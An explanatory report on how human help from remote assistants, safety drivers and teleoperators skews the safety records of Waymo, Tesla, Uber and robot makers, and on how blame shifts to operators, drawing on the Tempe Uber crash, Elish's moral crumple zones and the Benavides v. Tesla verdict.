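Waymo discloses more than its competitors. Besides the roughly 70 assistants and 3,000 cars described earlier, its February 2026 letter reported more than 400,000 paid trips and more than 4 million driverless miles a week. Waymo reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. In June, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the reduction at 94% over more than 220 million miles. Waymo's September 24 update gives the current figure, 95%. For crashes causing any injury, the reduction is 82%, or 841 fewer crashes.

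The staffing figures show that people in offices are not secretly driving the cars. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles in an average hour, so 70 remote drivers would each have to cover 340 miles an hour. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* also treats the ratio of staff to cars as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control the vast majority of the time.

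The head count sets only a very loose upper limit on how much the staff help. If each answer took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 people working without a break could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The same 70 people could also spend most of their shifts waiting.

One outside check on the crash figures is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS researchers took crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million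 driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. California is a partial exception, since CPUC, the state's regulator of passenger services, collects driverless mileage every quarter. The crash rate for human drivers is also uncertain. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that about half of all crashes involving human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. The exact size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but an independent group using a different method and a broader class of crash also found a large one.

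None of this separates the machine's own safety from the effect of its helpers. In the harm-rate formula, a crash record is an observation of H, the total, and doesn't show how much harm the staff prevented or caused. The delivery robots in the earlier example caused 3.8 harmful events per million hours with their staff and would have caused 10 without them. A safer fleet might cause 3.8 even without help and employ staff only to save time. The two makers would publish identical records, and the difference would become apparent only when staff were unavailable.

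H is the right figure for a passenger deciding whether to take a ride tonight, provided that tonight's staffing is similar to the staffing during the period the record covers. It is a poor guide if the company plans to halve the number of assistants per car, or if a city wants to know what will happen in an earthquake. It also doesn't measure how safe the software would be without human help.

Uncounted help from remote staff could make Waymo's automation look considerably safer than it is, but the automation alone probably still crashes less than human drivers do. Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes, or one for every 20 that human drivers would have. For the automation alone to be no better than human drivers, remote staff would have to be preventing 19 of every 20 serious crashes it was heading for. They are very unlikely to manage that, because they take seconds to answer and cannot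 brake the car. If they prevented half, which still seems generous, the automation alone would have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. On the broader IIHS measure, the same assumption would cut the reduction from 68% to 36%.

This calculation assumes that "the automation alone" has a single meaning, but a car that gets no reply could either wait where it is or go ahead on its own best guess. If it waits, it may block the road without crashing any more often. If it goes ahead, traffic keeps moving, but the car makes any mistakes that a person would have caught.

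### How much of Waymo's reply can outsiders check?

Waymo's better defence than trade secrecy is that a count of requests measures the wrong thing, because its cars also send requests when they could manage without an answer. Waymo says the automation resolves "a vast majority" of requests before a person answers. It also says software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and it expects further reductions. The requests, it says, are not meant for avoiding collisions, which the automation does by itself. If all of this is right, the assistants mostly keep the service moving, and the automation is largely responsible for the crash record.

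Outsiders cannot check the claim that cars settle the "vast majority" of requests themselves, because Waymo gives no percentage and no total. Even a high percentage might leave people answering many requests. If cars sent 100,000 requests and settled 95% of them, people would still answer 5,000. Those 5,000 would probably include the hardest cases, because the cars had failed to settle them.

The fall in requests per mile is equally hard to check without a starting rate, a current rate and dates. The rate falls when the software can handle more situations, which is plainly an improvement, but it also falls when engineers let the software proceed with less certainty, which may not be. To tell the two apart, a reader would need to know whether the cars made more mistakes in situations where they no longer requested help. And because Waymo's mileage is growing fast, the assistants could be answering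 as many requests as before even if the rate had halved.

The claim about collisions is the easiest to examine, because an assistant who takes seconds to reply cannot prevent a crash when the car has one second to brake. In 2025, Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and assessed whether the work met the definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving. Waymo reports that the audit confirmed its practices follow the AVSC guidance. The audit provides independent support for the statement that nobody drives the cars remotely, although the guidance comes from the industry and Waymo's summary does not include a count of interventions.

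Federal crash reports also provide a little evidence of human help. Waymo and Zoox do not ask the government to withhold the written descriptions of their crashes, so readers can look for cases in which a remote worker took part. But the reports do not include cases in which a worker recognised a hazard and kept the car from crashing.

Help that isn't "collision avoidance" can also affect whether a car crashes. An assistant who tells a car that the vehicle ahead is a school bus may prevent a child's death half a minute later, without any emergency occurring. Wrong information can also make a crash more likely. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant misinformed it. Even if Waymo is right that its assistants never perform emergency manoeuvres, they may still raise or lower its crash rate.

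Waymo said it objected to putting these details in a letter that Markey might publish. That objection would not prevent a regulator from collecting them in confidence, and Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car.

### What happened when San Francisco lost power?

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many robotaxis requested human help at once.

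Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a person to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The confirmation requests came in "a concentrated spike" and formed a backlog, and slow replies sometimes added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

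This account shows more about how the cars depend on people than the letter to Markey does. A backlog of requests to staff can delay a car only if the car is waiting for a reply. Waymo says its software can cross a dark junction, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that it often does. But the company's procedure required at least some of the cars to wait for a person's reply before moving. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and had found them effective in smaller outages.

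The 7,000 crossings include some that a person confirmed, but Waymo does not say how many. The cars may have handled the crossings well, with nearly all crossing unaided and a minority getting stuck, or they may have relied heavily on staff, as would be the case if people confirmed half of the crossings.

The city's figures show worse disruption than Waymo described. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though that may include repeated stoppages by the same cars. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 instances. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

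This was a test of what happens when nobody answers, and the outcome was mixed. These accounts describe obstruction but no collisions caused by the waiting cars, so stopping seems to have protected the people inside and immediately around them. But the stopped cars endangered whoever was waiting for the ambulance. A record of crashes per mile doesn't include that hazard, no matter how many cars stop or for how long.

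As in the previous section's snowstorm example, many cars needed help in the same minutes during the outage. An average ratio of staff to cars is a weak guarantee that enough staff will be available at such times. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford, some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets might mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

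Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his own essay, he links the two: remote help needs surge capacity for events such as power cuts, and the more readily a car asks for help, the larger the surge. Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need for rules on how operators use remote assistance.

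Waymo announced a software update to make its cars request human confirmation less often. The update gives them information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog in the next outage, but it also removes a human check. Whether that makes the cars more dangerous depends on how often workers told a car not to go when it would otherwise have gone. Waymo's logs should contain that number, but until the company publishes it, outsiders can't tell whether the confirmations improved safety.

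Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on January 9, 2026, state officials asked Waymo how many cars had stalled and when, and its representative declined to answer in public, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing on March 2, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described new training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would have more capacity. Two weeks earlier, it had given Markey a global head count and a fleet size, but these give only an average ratio, and the useful ratio for a power cut is the one in the affected city at the worst hour.

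### What do Tesla's figures count?

Tesla's remote staff can do more than Waymo's. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its route and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says its staff rarely drive remotely, and do so to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Because they sometimes drive, Markey is especially concerned that Tesla refuses to say how often they step in.

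Low speed limits the damage from remote driving but does not prevent crashes. Gadget Review's *Tesla Robotaxi Teleoperators Are Crashing Cars Into Fences and Barricades* describes two crashes from federal reports. In July 2025, after the automation stopped and would not continue, a remote worker drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Six months later, another worker helping a stuck car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

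These two crashes count against the robotaxi service, although a person was driving. A record that mixes human and machine work can therefore make the machine look worse as well as better. Reporting who was controlling the vehicle would correct both errors. Fortune (2026) found in February that Tesla was using federal confidentiality rules to leave the descriptions out of its crash reports. Without those descriptions, readers could not have sorted the crashes by who was in control.

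The more important human help in Tesla's record came from inside the cars. Gadget Review reports that the Austin robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, over roughly 800,000 miles. Electrek points out that every car contributing to the reported mileage carried a safety monitor who could intervene at any moment. If those monitors prevented any crashes, the automation would have done worse without them. Electrek's comparison with ordinary drivers, who crash far less often by its count, needs more caution because companies report minor bumps that people seldom report. The effect can be large, since IIHS found that barely a fifth of the reported crashes would normally be reported to the police.

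In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that robotaxis were driving with "no safety monitor in the car". According to Futurism, Electrek reported at the time that Tesla appeared to have people following the robotaxis in other cars for the whole trip. Musk's statement could still be literally true, but whether those miles should count as unsupervised depends on what the followers could do. An employee who can stop the robotaxi with a button is still supervising it, while one who can only watch and phone for help contributes much less to its safety. Tesla has not explained which role the followers had.

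Tesla also publishes crash statistics for customers who use its driver-assistance software in their own cars. For the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with the system engaged. This is more than 100 times the distance between crashes in the Austin fleet. The gap does not measure how good the software is, because the two figures may cover different roads and kinds of crash, and the customer's car has a driver who is supposed to watch constantly and take over when needed.

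The customer figure may fairly describe how safely attentive owners and the software drive together, but it is misleading as a prediction of how the software will perform with the owner asleep or absent. Every time an owner grabbed the wheel and avoided a crash, the system's record gained safe miles. To remove that credit, an analyst would have to find the interventions and work out which ones prevented crashes.

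### Can a simulation take the person out again?

*Counterfactual replay* simulates what would have happened if the person had not acted. Say a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist. Engineers load the positions and speeds recorded just before the driver braked into a simulator and let the driving software continue on its own. They also have to model how the cyclist would have moved. If the simulated car stops in time, the driver didn't need to brake. If it hits the cyclist, the engineers record a simulated collision and estimate how severe it would have been.

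Waymo used this method in a 2020 paper on its road safety record around Phoenix. The paper covered about 6.1 million miles, nearly all of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. It listed 47 contacts between Waymo's cars and other road users or objects. Of these, 18 happened on the road, and 29 came from simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Counting only the actual contacts would have left out more than half of the list and made the cars look safer. Because the paper included the simulated contacts, readers could see how much the operators' help mattered and dispute the estimate.

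They could reasonably dispute it, because the result depends on how the simulated people behave. For example, a collision becomes a near miss if the simulated cyclist swerves. The engineers who write the model usually work for the company that benefits from a lower count. The method also becomes less reliable the further it runs from the recorded moment, since each simulated action changes what everyone else would do next. It works best for takeovers that happen a second or two before a possible impact.

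Safety comparisons now largely avoid this problem by excluding driving with a human operator in the car. Waymo's safety page now compares only "rider-only" miles, which have no human driver in the car, and IIHS likewise set aside the 25 Waymo crashes that happened under supervision. This is an improvement, because no simulation is as convincing as driving with an empty driver's seat. But the remaining records still include driving helped by remote assistants.

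Simulating what would have happened without human help would be harder for remote advice than for a takeover. If a remote worker directs a car around a blocked lane, the car might otherwise have waited four minutes while other drivers squeezed past. No simulator can reliably predict the outcome of that wait.

A simpler measure is possible, though. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with their requests, and the worker either approves it or suggests another. The company could count how often the worker chose a different plan, which is close to the second half of Markey's question. When the worker approves a plan, the car would have done the same thing without help, unless it would have kept waiting. Engineers would then need to simulate only the plans that the worker replaced, to see which would have led to harm. The simulation would have to include the car's own safety checks, which might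 have stopped some of those plans.

The companies already have much of the material needed to estimate how many crashes their remote staff prevent or cause. May Mobility reviews its remote sessions and, when it thinks a worker could have done better, builds a simulation of the event for training. Waymo trains its assistants on playbacks of recorded events. Nothing in the seven letters to Markey suggests that any company has used such material to make this estimate.

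### How should robot makers count help?

Makers of humanoid and household robots have almost no public safety record, so there is little for human help to distort. The public usually first sees these robots in demonstrations, where a person may be controlling the robot from another room, which is called teleoperation. If a teleoperated robot folds a shirt, its hands, joints and cameras are good enough for the job, but the demonstration doesn't show that the software can decide where to grip the sleeve, or that it would stop if a child's fingers were under the shirt.

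Audiences tend to assume that a robot is acting by itself unless told otherwise. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids mixed with guests and served drinks, and it emerged afterwards that people had been assisting them remotely. The robotics company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for its household robot NEO a year later, telling customers that a remote employee could guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. That disclosure lets buyers ask sensible questions about safety and privacy. A label on a video could be similarly useful if it stated which movements a person controlled and how many attempts the maker filmed.

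The success rate in a robot-learning paper depends on how the researchers count attempts in which a person helped. A robot might try to load a dishwasher 100 times, finishing 70 attempts alone, finishing 20 after a person corrects its grip, and failing 10. Its success rate is 90% if the researchers count the corrected attempts as successes, 70% if they count them as failures, and 87.5% if they leave them out. Only the 70% figure gives the share of all 100 attempts that the robot completed unaided.

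A well-designed study reports how often people helped separately from how often the robot succeeded. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this. During training, a person took over whenever the robot needed correcting, and the robot learned from those corrections. The interventions tapered off as training went on. This kind of intervention is a teaching method, and it doesn't inflate the results as long as the final tests are run without it.

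Even a test without corrections can include help that nobody counts. Someone may put the plates back after each attempt, choose a starting position that the robot can manage, or press the stop button when an arm swings too close to a face. These stops matter most for a safety claim. If a researcher stops the arm and the paper records only a failed attempt, readers won't know that the robot nearly hit someone. A maker who wants to sell that robot to a family needs a separate count of such stops, with a replay or at least a judgement of what the arm would have done next.

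## Does crediting a human operator also shift the blame to them?

Critics of human-fallback credit object that the machine gets the credit when a human operator prevents an accident, but the operator gets the blame for failing to prevent one. For example, a researcher who stops a robot arm just before it hits someone may not appear in the published results, but if they are half a second late, the accident report will probably name them.

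### What is a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over its behaviour. Elish deliberately reverses the roles, so that the person protects the technology's reputation.

Elish, an anthropologist, argues that automation shifts much of the control to designers, managers and software, while rules and public expectations leave responsibility with whoever was closest to the accident. Her two main examples are accidents in which the operators made real mistakes.

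In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed and backup pumps started. But a relief valve had jammed open and was letting cooling water escape, and someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, with nothing in the control room to show it. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and turned off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

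The operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from a separate tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission criticised the whole organisation but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

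Elish's other example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and the flight computer withdrew its protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. One pilot pulled the nose up instead. The other pushed his stick forward, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but each time a pilot did so, the warning came back.

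The French investigators described failures of design, training and crew response. Elish found that American news reports focused on the crew, and one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors because of icing.

Her account of how regulators certify autopilots is the part most relevant to safety cases. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. This is a form of credit for human fallback, because it assumes that a pilot can do what is needed in that time. If the autopilot gives the required time and the aircraft then crashes, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot can be said to have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls.

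Elish does not claim that the operators in her examples were blameless. She accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, but expects them to influence courts and official reports. She writes that a person can become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally", so a company cannot answer her by showing that it never planned to blame its staff.

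Elish does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry, and that technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who reported pain. Blame is more likely to fall on an operator when the accident is public at once and the operator had a visible chance to prevent it. A maker that wants credit for its operators has to argue that they will have that chance.

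### How could credit turn into blame?

Elish's argument suggests how crediting an operator in a safety case could lead to blaming them, though she does not discuss safety cases. A manufacturer first assumes that a person will intervene when the machine fails, then writes that assumption into a job description, which makes intervening a duty. When the person fails to intervene, managers or investigators find a breach of duty and record human error.

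Credit for human operators predicts how often they will succeed, but once that assumption becomes a duty, they have to succeed every time. The staff in the delivery-robot example averted 90% of the dangerous failures they heard about in time, which left 0.8 harmful events per million hours. An honest maker would include those events in its safety claim and accept them as part of the design. But training manuals don't allow staff to miss one rescue in ten, so a worker who misses one has broken a rule that the maker never expected staff to keep perfectly.

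That does not excuse every miss. The missed tenth could include one case where the worker fell asleep and another where the screen froze, and only the first worker deserves much blame. The average combines both kinds of case, so somebody has to examine what each worker could see and do at the time.

Credit does not always create a duty, either. Under ISO 26262, car engineers take credit for a driver pressing harder when the power brakes fail, but nobody assigns the driver that task. Aurora says its trucks would be safe even if nobody answered their requests, so it takes no credit for an answer, but it could still discipline an employee who ignored a request. Removing the human from a safety calculation would therefore not be enough to protect them from blame.

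When an operator fails to prevent an accident, whether investigators attribute it to human error depends on who they are and what evidence they can find. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB could question Boeing's assumptions as well as the crews' actions, because Boeing had recorded what it expected of pilots. If a company relies on operators without writing down what it expects of them, investigators have less evidence against the design, and the operator's mistake may be the easiest thing to prove.

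### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

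The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, in case the alarm was false, and to leave the supervisor to act. It did not warn her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid Herzberg within Uber's braking limit, and Uber did not let it brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact.

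The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favourable result and assumed that the sensors would work ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

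Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the impact. She looked up about a second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Streaming records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of her time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

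NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a different account from her lawyers, who said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Whether she was watching the show or reading work messages affects how blameworthy she was, but in both accounts her eyes were off the road.

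The car's records also show that the automation signalled it was disengaging about 19 minutes before the crash, and that she took control three seconds later. One takeover is weak evidence of her general alertness. But if she needed three seconds to respond to an alarm, the one that came 0.2 seconds before the impact was useless to her, and Uber's design depended on her noticing the danger without an alarm.

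### What did Uber leave to its supervisors?

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its supervisors to look out for them, and supervisors told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber had therefore left its supervisors to handle a known hazard that its software was not designed to anticipate. The NTSB described the supervisor as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency.

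Uber also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to make notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. A second employee might have noticed Herzberg, or noticed Vasquez looking at a phone.

A camera in each car filmed the supervisor, so Uber could have checked whether its supervisors were paying attention. Managers rarely looked at the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still identified 18 supervisors who had broken the rule against using phones. They retrained nine and fired nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

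At the time, Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan or safety department. It relied heavily on its supervisors but had never written down a figure for how often they would succeed. Blame therefore shifted to them through the company's operating rules, which already required them to step in when the automation failed, rather than through a number in a safety case.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If it is typical, a company should plan for it, and the evidence could support giving Uber's failure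 to do so more weight than the NTSB did by ranking it below Vasquez's distraction.

But the NTSB states that it does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its ranking of causes still shapes what the public hears. NHPR, for example, reported that the board found Vasquez's inattention to be the main cause.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death?

Soon after the crash, the Tempe police chief would not rule out charges against the supervisor, Vasquez, but said Uber was probably not at fault. Uber was cleared of criminal liability a year after the crash, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced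 her to three years of supervised probation.

At the hearing, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame and that a crash was only a matter of time once the company put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Both statements can be true, because the lawyer was describing how likely a crash was across a fleet of such cars, while the prosecutor was describing what one person did on one night.

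Uber did suffer consequences. Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state, and the company closed its operation there. Before it resumed testing elsewhere in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car, added real-time monitoring of attention and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of its software identified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. These changes show that Uber had many ways to reduce the risk before the crash that were not available to Vasquez.

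Elish's term fits Vasquez only partly. She did not choose the software, the braking rules or the single-person crew, but she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, which is far more control than the technicians who ran the Therac-25 had. She was at fault by any ordinary standard, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching television. But the blame still shifted to her in one respect, because prosecutors had declined to charge Uber and the criminal case addressed only her conduct.

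The contrast in outcomes could have arisen without anyone favouring the machine. Criminal law mostly deals with what particular people did, and prosecutors had video of one person looking down. A series of engineering and staffing decisions made by many people is much harder to prosecute. The effect on the operator is the same whatever the reason. Elish told MIT Technology Review that society needs to ask who bears the risk of technology companies' experiments, and that regulators should consider whether the role they give safety drivers is reasonable.

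### Do people blame humans more than machines?

Experiments can separate the effect of being human from the effect of making a mistake, which a single crash cannot do. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to allocate blame in hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

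The Tempe crash was of that last kind, because the software misjudged Herzberg's path and the supervisor was not watching. The finding suggests that the public would overlook part of the machine's failure when the human backup also fails. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore do too little to correct faulty automation, and suggested that national rules might be needed.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found no such difference. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, used short stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story two agents, a human and a machine, acted independently, and either could break or follow the norms of the situation. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and the size of that effect did not depend on whether the agent was human. In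 the third, more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

The two papers conflict on whether people judge machines less harshly, but they tested slightly different situations. Meier and colleagues chose independent agents because earlier research had concentrated on supervised machines or on a single agent. Awad's shared-control cases are closer to the Tempe crash, since a safety driver is explicitly assigned to correct the car. People may judge a supervisor more harshly because the supervisor's job is to stop the machine's mistakes. Neither paper's scenarios cover a remote assistant, who may receive a misleading question from a car and cannot brake it.

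Even if Meier and colleagues are right that people apply the same standard to both, the operator may still be blamed unfairly, because norms differ in who writes them and how visible they are. Uber's rule that supervisors must watch the road was simple, and a video showed Vasquez breaking it. The company's corresponding failures, such as discarding an object's history whenever its classification changed, broke no rule that the public would recognise. If people assign blame based on norm violations, they will blame the operator when the company has written strict norms for its staff and vague ones for its machine.

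Timing can have a similar effect. Participants in an experiment learn about both agents' conduct at once, but after the Tempe crash, the public saw video of Vasquez looking down within days and the NTSB's first account of the software failures only two months later. Elish describes coverage that first focused on the death and then quickly turned to the driver as the cause. If blaming one party reduces blame for another, as in the third study, the evidence that comes out first may have a more lasting influence on who is blamed. This is only a plausible extension of the study, because Meier and colleagues did not report on the order in which people learn the facts.

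### Do companies escape liability?

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best example of a case showing that companies can't always shift the blame to the driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

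McGee's behaviour resembled Vasquez's, but in the civil case a jury also considered the manufacturer's conduct. On August 1, 2025, it found Tesla partly responsible, with 33% of the fault according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a law firm's analysis from a defence perspective, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, the latter against Tesla alone.

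The jury therefore considered the driver mostly to blame and still ordered the company to pay $243 million. Blaming one party more need not mean blaming the other less, even if the participants in Meier's third study treated blame that way. In Electrek's view, the verdict matters because jurors saw Tesla's internal evidence and could weigh it against the company's marketing. No criminal jury made that comparison for Uber, because prosecutors never charged the company.

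In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several arguments on appeal concern how far a driver's fault should shield the manufacturer. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that the $200 million award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That inference is weak on its own, because a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if the driver did more to cause the crash. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a good reason to reverse the award if the court agreed.

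The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. On the reported figures, that limit would be about $129 million. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law already sets the limit. Their arguments concern the size of the penalty more than who caused the crash.

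The two sides also describe the driver's mistake differently. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla's car was defective and that McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was. If so, his inattention resulted partly from what he had been told about it. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and no defect did.

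Legislators could also change how much a driver's mistake protects the company. Electrek reports that a Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

One verdict, still under appeal, is not enough to establish how often manufacturers pay damages. It also came from a civil suit by the victims, in which both the driver and the company could be liable. In criminal cases, prosecutors still tend to charge the driver rather than the manufacturer. NHPR reports that a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people. Prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving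 system.

McGee was also a customer, whereas Vasquez was an employee doing a task her employer had designed. Remote assistants are employees too, or work for contractors, but they have much less control of the car than McGee or Vasquez had.

### Who gets the credit for successful rescues?

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that people in a moral crumple zone also do unseen work before anything visibly fails. They correct the system's errors day after day and so prevent most accidents, but the public attributes the resulting reliability to the machine. Leaving human fallback uncounted therefore also denies workers recognition for the expertise that keeps the system working.

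Medsker and Virmani write mainly about AI software that can act on its own, and they draw on research into the hidden workers who label data and moderate content. Their claim that autonomous systems typically depend on human corrections does not hold for every robot. Waymo's assistants, for example, probably account for only part of its low crash rate. The claim is more plausible for an early test fleet with a supervisor in every car, where a single intervention could prevent a death. The amount of human help therefore has to be measured in each case.

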